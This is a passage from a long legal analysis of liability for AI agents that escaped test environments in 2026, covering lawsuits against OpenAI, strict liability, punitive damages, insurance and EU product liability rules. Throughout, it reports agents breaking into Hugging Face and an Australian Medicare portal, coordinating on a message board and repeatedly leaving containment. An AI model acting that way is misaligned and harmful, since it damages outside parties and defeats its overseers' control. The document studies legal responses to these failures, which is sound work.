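The statute doesn't define a violation, so the judge has to choose a reasonable way to count them. A court probably wouldn't count every action separately, because that would turn a single break-in into thousands of violations. It might also exclude some of the 80 incidents, since an agent that misbehaved only inside OpenAI's own network may not have broken any law.

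Misleading statements are a more realistic route to a large penalty. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each misleading marketing communication. If 100,000 Californians received a false assurance about OpenAI's testing and a judge counted each of them, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. Bonta would have to prove that the assurance was misleading and that it reached that many people.

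Disgorgement, the surrender of profits from unlawful conduct, has no fixed limit, but it is difficult to connect particular profits with the conduct. OpenAI never sold the research model, but it may have finished other products sooner because it didn't stop to repair its test environment. If skipping a two-week pause let OpenAI release a product two weeks earlier, and that product earned $10 million a day in profit, the state could argue that OpenAI gained $140 million. OpenAI would reply that nobody can know when it would otherwise have released the product.

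The injunction may matter more than either payment because it would apply to future tests. Reuters reports that Bonta wants an order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. A judge would have to define "safely" specifically enough to enforce, for example by requiring an automatic stop whenever an agent crosses a boundary. An outside inspector could report to the court on whether OpenAI was complying. If the company knowingly disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt.

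### OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the major developers have identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address its models' misbehaviour.

He is right that the problem is common, as the breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google show. But a factory can't defend its own pollution by pointing to the factory next door, and Bonta may sue other developers too. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. The reply may even help the state, because OpenAI can't easily call a danger unforeseeable when every major developer has identified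 it.

The comparison with other developers helps OpenAI more on the question of what precautions were reasonable. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and similar nonprofits have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. If that is standard practice, OpenAI may not have fallen below it. A court could still find the whole industry's practice inadequate, as Judge Hand did with the tugs that had no working radios.

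Pusateri's point is strongest as an objection to the remedy. An injunction against OpenAI would do nothing about agents that other companies are testing, and it could put OpenAI at a disadvantage if its competitors kept testing as before. A statute that applied to every developer would avoid both problems, but California would have to wait for legislators to pass one.

### Florida's motion and the federal inquiry

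Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a much broader order. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users, and also asked the court to abate a public nuisance. On 28 September he filed a motion for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and outside approval. The motion also includes demands about ChatGPT that are unrelated to containment, such as a ban on offering it to minors in Florida.

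Uthmeier relies heavily on OpenAI's own warnings. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI shouldn't train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had written of a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," Uthmeier wrote, as quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). But the executives were asking for rules covering the whole industry, and a judge can't write those in a case against one company.

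The motion has other weaknesses. It asks a judge to restrict OpenAI before a trial has established whether the company acted unlawfully, and it relies on test failures that had little to do with the original complaint about ChatGPT. It also leaves open who would approve a model and by what standard. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* notes that the consumer law behind the motion provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". An order confined to Florida would barely affect a company that develops its models elsewhere.

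Pusateri responded that OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. That makes an emergency order look less urgent, but OpenAI can end the pause at any time. The judge had not yet ruled in late September, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

Bonta's narrower request would be easier for a court to grant, and a San Francisco judge has direct authority over a company based in the city. California also has more to lose from a general halt. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a projected surplus.

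The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law nationwide, is conducting a wider inquiry. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The confirmation is not an accusation that any of them broke the law. The agency can demand documents from several companies and compare them, which neither Bonta's lawsuit nor Uthmeier's is designed to do. If it found deceptive claims about containment, it could seek an order against each company responsible, though it generally can't collect civil penalties for a first violation of the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

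## Proposals for strict liability and compulsory insurance

A developer that takes every reasonable precaution is not liable in negligence if an agent escapes anyway. Some lawyers want the developer to pay for the harm even then, and they can cite the old rule in Rylands v Fletcher, which imposes strict liability for dangerous things that escape from a defendant's land.

In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a Lancashire mill owner liable for a flood even though he had not been careless himself. Contractors he hired to build a reservoir had failed to seal some disused mine shafts beneath it, and the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Under the rule, someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The case resembles an AI containment failure, including the involvement of an outside contractor.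 English judges have since narrowed the rule to extraordinary uses of land that damage somebody else's land, which would exclude most intrusions into servers. Most American states accepted some version of the rule, though Texas refused in 1936.

Animal law offers another comparison. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable from the start, but under the traditional rule a dog's owner was strictly liable only after learning that the particular dog was dangerous. Most AI agents do useful work without hurting anyone, so the dog is probably the better analogy. By that rule, a developer would become strictly liable once it knew that a model tended to leave its test environment, as OpenAI's staff had seen an agent do in late May. However, a court would have to extend the animal rules considerably to cover software.

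### Is testing a hacking agent abnormally dangerous?

American courts usually start from section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The judge weighs the factors together, and none is decisive alone.

The judge considers how likely the activity is to harm people, land or belongings, and how serious the harm would be. As in a negligence claim, the two sides would dispute whether to assess the risk of a single run or of a whole programme of tests. The known damage from the 2026 breaches is modest, so a claimant would have to argue from what a hacking agent could do if it reached, say, a hospital.

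Another factor, often the most important, is whether reasonable care can remove the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak. Most strict liability claims over the misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google would fail under the same reasoning. Evidence that OpenAI could easily have stopped the agents would likewise weaken Hugging Face's case for strict liability, even as it strengthened its negligence claim.

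The judge also asks whether the activity is in common use. Few companies test unreleased agents with the safeguards off, which helps claimants for now. Ramakrishnan expects highly dangerous models to spread, and notes that the newer Third Restatement rules out strict liability altogether for an activity in common use. Even if such models spread, testing them without safeguards may remain unusual, just as ordinary people drive cars but don't crash-test them.

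Whether the activity suits its location is easier to judge for a dynamite store than for software. The relevant location is probably the network, so a test would suit its location only if the machines had no route to the internet. The last factor, the activity's value to the community, favours developers because these tests reveal dangers before the public is exposed to them.

A judge would probably not call today's tests abnormally dangerous. Even if one did, both Restatements confine this kind of strict liability to physical harm to people and property, so the economic loss rule could block Hugging Face's claim for staff time and new credentials, as it does in negligence.

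### Why careful testing can still do too much harm

A negligence rule gives a developer reason to run each test carefully but little reason to consider how many tests it needs. Suppose that careful testing still leads to one breach in 100,000 runs, and that each breach costs outsiders $500,000. Each run then carries an expected loss of $5. Under negligence, a developer that gains $3 from one more run, perhaps through a slightly more precise score, will go ahead because it doesn't have to pay for accidents that reasonable care could not prevent. Under strict liability, it would stop once another run was worth less than $5 to it.

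A court could in theory decide that running the extra tests was itself careless, but in practice, as Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out, not building or deploying a system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution. Negligence law also requires only well-established safety practices, so it does little to reward developers for inventing better ones. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) considers the stronger incentive to invent them a major advantage of strict liability, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

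Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes, though it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a run is worth $3 to the developer and also produces safety knowledge worth $4 to everyone else. Society gains $7 at an expected cost of $5, but a strictly liable developer would cancel the run because it would pay the $5 and receive only $3. He cites vaccines as an example, since liability has probably driven some of them off the market.

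Weil would keep strict liability and pay for such benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change what the developer risks in any particular decision, and he doubts that legislators could design one precise enough to do so. His objection is persuasive for the millions of answers that a chatbot gives its users. Testing is easier to target with public money, because a government can pay for specified evaluations or run them itself, as the UK's AI Security Institute does.

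### Damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes strict liability, a new use of punitive damages, and compulsory insurance. The last two address losses too large for any defendant to pay. If a disaster bankrupts the developer or stops the courts from working, the victims cannot collect damages. A developer that knows this has too little reason to avoid the disaster.

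Courts normally award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use them to make the developer pay in advance for a possible catastrophe, after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. He calls such accidents near misses, but unlike near misses in incident reporting, they require an injured claimant who can sue.

Suppose an activity has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss that no firm could pay. The expected loss is

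0.000001 × $1 trillion = $1 million

Suppose the same activity has a one-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident that reaches court. For the developer to expect to pay the full $1 million, the punitive award in that case must be

$1 million ÷ 0.01 = $100 million

If the jury awarded only $1 million, the developer would expect to pay 1% of that, or $10,000, and could treat a serious risk as a minor business expense.

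A more general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

S is the claimant's punitive award, and N is the expected loss that nobody could collect, which is $1 million in the example. C<sub>P</sub> is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total collectable harm the developer should have expected beforehand. If the smaller accident costs the claimant $5 million, C<sub>T</sub> is 1% of that, or $50,000. C<sub>P</sub> divided by C<sub>T</sub> is 100, and multiplying that by N again gives an award of $100 million.

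E measures how much precautions that reduce a harm also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. E<sub>A</sub> is the average across all the collectable harms.

This part of the formula would lead to different punitive awards for the 2026 breaches. Checking a fictional company's name against real domains would have prevented some of the breaches in Irregular's tests but would do little to stop an agent able to defeat a well-built barrier, so a jury should add only a small punitive award for those breaches, if any. Better monitoring of agents that cooperate would plausibly have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion and also reduced the chance of something far worse, so the award for that intrusion should be larger.

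Weil's explanation leaves some doubt about how to measure C<sub>T</sub>. He defines it as expected harm, but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. In the example, this would make C<sub>T</sub> $5 million rather than $50,000 and reduce the award to $1 million. His best-known illustration has the same difficulty. An AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Because the system also carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. Those awards make the developer bear the whole risk only if it was certain beforehand that such a case would reach court.

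The bigger difficulty is estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred. If the true figure in the first example were one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the award would have to be $10 billion. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how one system failed. In an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he adds that juries can be quite inaccurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. That may be optimistic, since jurors who have just met an injured claimant and heard experts discuss human extinction are more likely to set the figure too high than too low.

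### What the Constitution allows

Existing law generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants. California requires clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud, and for a company the proof must involve an officer, director or managing agent. OpenAI's statement that its responsible leaders didn't know about the agents' message board would therefore matter a great deal. Weil concedes that courts couldn't drop the malice or recklessness requirement for AI alone, and he considers legislation the likelier route.

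A statute can't remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. In the invented example, the punitive award has to be 20 times the compensation, or $100 million on top of $5 million. If a court cut the award to nine times the compensation, the developer would pay $45 million in punitive damages and bear less than half of the catastrophic risk. In the drug trial, the multiple is 200, so the developer would bear under 5% of the risk after the same cut.

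Weil can cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that group would include nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would hurt. A legislature might have more success with a separate charge payable to the state, and Weil already proposes sending part of each award to an AI safety fund.

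### Developers that can't pay

Strict liability works badly on a company with too little money. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. It can choose among three levels of precaution. If it is strictly liable, it can lose at most its $5 billion, which gives these results:

| Spending on precautions | Remaining chance of disaster | Outsiders' expected loss | Developer's expected payment | Developer's total cost |
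|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The developer chooses the cheapest level, although society would benefit enormously from the most expensive. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better because extra precautions may free the developer from liability altogether. If a court accepted the $50 million level as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million. But his figures don't support the argument if the court required the $200 million level, because the developer would then do better to stay at the cheapest level and risk losing everything.

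Weil's punitive damages are meant to solve this problem by making the developer pay earlier, but the developer's limited assets constrain them too. At the cheapest level, outsiders' expected loss is $2 billion. If a smaller case had a one-in-10 chance of reaching court, the punitive award would have to be $20 billion, four times the developer's assets. Weil acknowledges that the scheme works best when small accidents are common compared with catastrophes, and that the threat of liability could lead companies to eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the large ones. OpenAI's 80 losses of control suggest that early warnings are now plentiful, though few have produced a claimant.

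Using an economic model of AI products, Chen et al. find that making developers pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can leave society better off, even if it reduces spending on research. For extreme risks, they find that regulation can work better than liability.

### Insurance, and insurers that won't sell it

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. An insurer with its own money at stake has good reason to inspect a test environment before selling a policy. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to train or deploy the model. A test of an unreleased agent falls between training and deployment, so a statute would need to mention it.

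Insurance alone would do little about the largest losses. In the interview with Filan, Weil puts the upper limit of current policies at around $10 billion. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they write regulations, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. An insurer with a one-in-a-million chance of paying $10 billion has an expected cost of $10,000, while the expected loss in the invented example is $1 million. If the policy also covered the $100 million punitive award, its expected cost would rise by the missing $1 million. But California doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages, so the state would have to change that rule too.

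Some insurers want to cover less AI risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. If hardly any insurers will sell a policy, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban. Weil accepts that outcome for a developer that can't persuade an insurer its system is safe. But insurers may also refuse because they have too little data to set a price, whether or not the system is dangerous. Reliable counts of containment failures would help them price the risk.

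The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of nuclear plants to carry insurance and caps their liability. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors once suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Weil rejects it because the public bears any loss above the cap, and he wants developers to worry most about those losses.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another proposal, shared residual liability, under which AI companies would pay part of the cost of one another's catastrophic failures. Careful companies would sometimes pay for careless ones, which seems unfair. But a developer that found a fault in its evaluator's test environment would have a financial reason to warn rivals using the same evaluator.

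### Small developers and useful tests

Requiring insurance based on a model's capability rather than the company's size would exempt most small developers, because few of them train the most dangerous models. Evaluators such as Irregular would still need insurance, since they handle the same models as their clients, but with far less money. Strict liability might drive some evaluators out of business, leaving developers with fewer outsiders to test their work.

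A rule that covered only testing would also be self-defeating, since a developer could escape liability by testing less and releasing a model it understood poorly. Extending the rule to harm after release would largely fix this, because developers that skipped tests would have to pay more later.

Some objections to strict liability concern its effects inside the company. Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following best practice will protect them in court. Under strict liability, the lawyers lose that argument. Weil would answer that the leaders then have a better reason to take precautions, because they need to avoid the accident itself.

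RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the summary of a panel discussion, lists safe harbours among six possible tools. A safe harbour protects companies that follow an approved set of precautions. Small developers would know in advance what they had to do, but victims of an agent that got past the approved precautions would again bear their own losses.

### Causation and evidence under strict liability

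Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still prove causation. Hugging Face couldn't name the company behind the intrusion into its systems until it and OpenAI compared records, and a claimant who can't name the developer can't recover damages under any liability standard. The problem would be worse if agents from two developers had entered the same system and each company blamed the other.

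RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers both models that inflict harm and models that people use to inflict it. Causation is usually harder to prove when a criminal has misused a model, because a court may blame the criminal instead of the developer. When an agent leaves its test environment by itself, there is no criminal to blame, so this obstacle mostly disappears. Some harms are still too indirect for any lawsuit. In Weil's example, one company's release pushes a rival to hurry, and the rival's system then hurts someone.

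Strict liability could also bring less evidence to light. A claimant who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less reason to search a developer's alert logs and internal debates, and Ramakrishnan notes that such searches have exposed dangerous products in other industries. He thinks claimants would still look for proof of bad conduct to win larger awards. Under Weil's scheme, they would look for the developer's estimates of catastrophic risk, which gives the developer another reason not to record them.

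### Bills in Congress and the states

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law. PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Claimants would still have to prove causation, though in some incidents a court could infer that the product was defective. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI.

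The bill gained more sponsors in March 2026 but had not become law by mid-June. At that time, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted federal law among the AI measures it follows, which concerns intimate images. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that the bill, if passed, would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment. It could therefore in principle cover the July intrusion, though OpenAI could still argue that its unreleased research model was not a product.

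The AI LEAD Act and a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 both count financial injury as harm. Blackburn's draft would expose developers to negligence and strict liability claims for such losses, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Either measure could therefore remove the economic loss rule as an obstacle for companies like Hugging Face, provided their claims fell within the measure's other terms.

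The escapes of 2026 have since changed what legislators are asking for. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 September several senators from both parties, citing cyberattacks by rogue agents, called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Grande also reported that a House Democrat published a draft a week later to make suing developers easier.

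State bills mostly protect people who use AI products. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would make chatbot providers strictly liable, but its central duty is to prevent injury to "a user", a term that does not include a company that an agent breaks into. The bill was still in committee on 10 November, according to Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026). California's Assembly Bill 316 is in force but creates no strict liability.

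The federal government may challenge states that go further. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. A state court ruling that extended the old strict liability rule for dangerous activities to AI agents would be a less obvious target, because that rule also applies to dynamite and reservoirs.

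## The European Union's product liability directive and its rules on evidence

Manufacturers in Europe have been strictly liable for defective products since 1985, but the old rules left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces them, expressly covers software, and its preamble says that software includes AI systems, even those that customers use over the internet. As is usual in American product liability law, the claimant must prove a defect, damage and causation, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

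The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old rules covered products launched before 9 December, so neither set of rules covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Agents launched earlier stay under the old rules unless a substantial update makes them count as new products.

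A directive works through national law, and member states had until 9 December to pass the necessary legislation. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no known progress. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Spain was still at an early stage in late October. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, but that its government still expected to meet the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, consumers there can't sue a private company under the directive itself, but the country's courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive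 as far as the wording of that law allows.

### Court-ordered disclosure

In much of Europe, litigants have far less power to demand each other's files than litigants in the United States. Article 9 of the directive expands access for people suing over a defective product. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing. The defendant can request the claimant's evidence on similar terms.

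A judge can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the preamble, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, this evidence includes documents the defendant has to create by compiling what it holds. That could help with the traces of AI agents, which METR and Redwood's investigators found too long to read without using AI agents themselves. A court might order the defendant to produce a timeline of what an agent did, with the trace entries that support it.

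Article 9 has two gaps that matter for AI agents. It applies only to the parties to the case, so a claimant who needs records from an outside evaluator has to rely on national law. It also doesn't require anyone to keep records.

### When a court must presume a defect

Article 10 pressures defendants to disclose relevant evidence by requiring the court to presume that the product was defective if they don't. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

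A further presumption applies if, even after disclosure, it is still excessively difficult to prove the defect or its causal link to the damage, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must presume it. Under the Council of the European Union's text, the claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult.

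Many European courts normally require a high degree of probability, so this lower standard could change the outcome of a case. A claimant whose evidence left the judge 70% sure that an agent was defective might lose under the ordinary standard and win under this one. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", though the directive may not permit this.

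The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

### A consumer and an agent without traces

Suppose a woman in Lithuania subscribes in January 2027 to a newly launched agent that organises files. She asks it to remove duplicate photographs from her laptop. It deletes the originals as well, and a specialist charges her €2,500 to recover them. The photographs were private, so the directive covers their loss. If she could have restored them from a backup at no charge, she would have had no material loss to claim.

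She sues the company that developed the agent and sold it to her. Under the directive, the company's terms of service can't exclude its liability. She gives the court her instruction to the agent, the laptop's record of the deletions and the specialist's bill. The judge finds the claim plausible and orders the company to disclose its traces, but it produces none.

If the company has the traces but withholds them, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The company could try to show that the woman had told the agent to delete everything, but the withheld traces would be its best evidence of that.

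The case is harder if the traces don't exist, because the company can argue that Article 9 covers only evidence at its disposal and so it has not failed to disclose anything. A judge may be reluctant to accept that argument if the company deleted the traces after she complained. The argument is stronger if the company never recorded any, and the directive does not settle the point.

She would then need another route to a presumption. Under the preamble, a product that lacks legally required logging breaks a safety rule, but the law requires logging only for some AI systems. Her best argument is probably that deleting originals when asked to remove duplicates is an obvious malfunction. Otherwise, she could argue that a defect is likely and that proving it is excessively difficult without a record of the agent's steps. The laptop's own record would help her prove causation.

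Her claim would fail if the agent had instead sent €2,500 to the wrong bank account. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

### The July intrusion under the directive

The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems falls outside the new rules because it happened in July 2026. If the same thing happened in 2027, the parties would first dispute whether the developer had placed the model on the market or put it into service. A developer that proves it did neither is not liable.

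Placing on the market means supplying a product for distribution, consumption or use in the Union as part of a business. This definition would exclude OpenAI's unreleased research model. OpenAI could also argue that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol under test, which lacked some of its usual safeguards, was not the product it sells.

"Putting into service" is broader and covers a product's first use in the Union in the course of business, if nobody has supplied it on the market before. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer under the directive. If a developer's staff in Dublin used an unreleased model every day to write code for sale, a claimant could plausibly argue that the developer had put it into service. It is less clear whether testing a model would count, and a test on American servers might not be use in the Union.

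In an older case, *Veedfald* (2001), a faulty fluid made in one Danish hospital ruined a kidney that another was preparing for transplant. The EU's Court of Justice held that the old directive applied even though nobody had sold the fluid. But the court indicated that it doesn't cover a product used against its maker's intention, for example before it is finished. An agent that escapes during a test looks much more like the unfinished product than like the fluid.

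Even if the model counted as being in service, Hugging Face could not use the directive, because only natural persons can claim. The limits on damage would also exclude nearly everything it lost. The table assumes that the agent was defective and that the developer had put it into service:

| Loss after an intrusion | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company's staff time and investigators | No | Companies can't claim, and the loss is purely financial |
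| A company server that the agent wiped | No | The owner is a company and uses it only for work |
| Private files that the agent copied | No | A leak is not destruction or corruption of data |
| A freelancer's files, used for work and at home, that the agent erased | No | Any professional use of the data rules out a claim |
| A private user's only copy of family photographs, erased | Yes | The data are private and the loss is covered |
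| Injury to a patient after an agent disables a hospital's systems | Yes | The patient is a natural person with a physical injury |

The rule is less strict for physical property. If the agent had ruined the freelancer's laptop, the freelancer could claim for it even though they used it partly for work.

A company can still sue for carelessness under national law, which the directive does not change. French law, for example, unlike California law, does not generally exclude purely financial losses. However, the company would have to prove fault and could not rely on the directive's evidence rules to do so.

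### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make those fault-based claims easier. It would have covered companies as well as individuals, and any damage that national law compensates.

The proposal had two main parts, one on evidence and one on causation. Under the first part, someone who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them could ask the company for evidence and, if it refused, ask a court to order disclosure even before suing. A claimant could also ask the court to order the company to preserve evidence. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. Under the second part, once the claimant had proved the defendant's fault and shown that an AI system's output caused the damage, the court could presume that the fault had led to the output.

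An order to preserve evidence would have filled a gap in the product liability directive, but it probably wouldn't have applied to the July intrusion. It would have been limited to "high-risk" systems, a category in the EU's AI Act that covers uses such as medical devices, hiring and policing, but not a model attacking practice targets. Hugging Face could perhaps have used the causation rule, but only after proving that OpenAI was careless, and causation is already one of the easier parts of its claim.

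In September 2024, the European Parliament's research service recommended a broader AI liability directive that included strict liability, as Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reports. A later study for Parliament found both the product liability directive and the proposed AI liability directive inadequate and called for strict liability for high-risk systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. That regime would still not cover most tests of hacking agents unless legislators also widened the high-risk category.

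### Why the Commission dropped it

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Commissioner Jozef Síkela has since blamed national governments, saying that there was "a big reluctance by the Council" and that nobody expected an agreement soon (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

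Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was drafting a committee's opinion on the proposal, welcomed the decision. *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* (Werner, 2025) summarises his case that the law was premature, lacked supporting evidence and could harm innovation. His objection to the timing was reasonable in 2025, when the new product liability rules were almost two years from taking effect. The escapes of 2026 have weakened his argument about evidence, but they do little to justify reviving a proposal that would hardly have covered them.

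Critics objected that the withdrawal would leave companies with different rules in each country. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, wrote in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* that the Commission "isn't simplifying — it's surrendering". Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, wanted to bring 27 national liability laws closer together. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee nevertheless voted in December 2025 against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

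The dispute resumed after the Hugging Face intrusion. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the AI Act does cover testing if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Even if he is right, the Act mainly lets regulators fine developers. According to Soares, Benifei objects that fines can punish a violation without compensating its victims.

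In a debate on 22 October, the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called for a liability act that covers testing and development, which the 2022 proposal did not address directly. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

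Italy has adopted its own evidence rules, which took effect on 30 September 2026. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* explains that an Italian court can order a party to disclose an AI system's logs in any civil claim over damage from the system's use. If the party refuses without good reason, the court can treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. The court can also presume causation when the damage comes from a breach of the AI Act.

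Unlike Article 9, the Italian rules let a court order third parties to disclose evidence, which could include an evaluator. But a third party that refuses faces a penalty of only €1,500 to €10,000, which a company like Irregular could easily afford. If one agent broke into companies in Italy and France, only the Italian company could rely on these rules.

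## Incident reporting laws applied to three containment failures

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, when OpenAI emailed a public inbox. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

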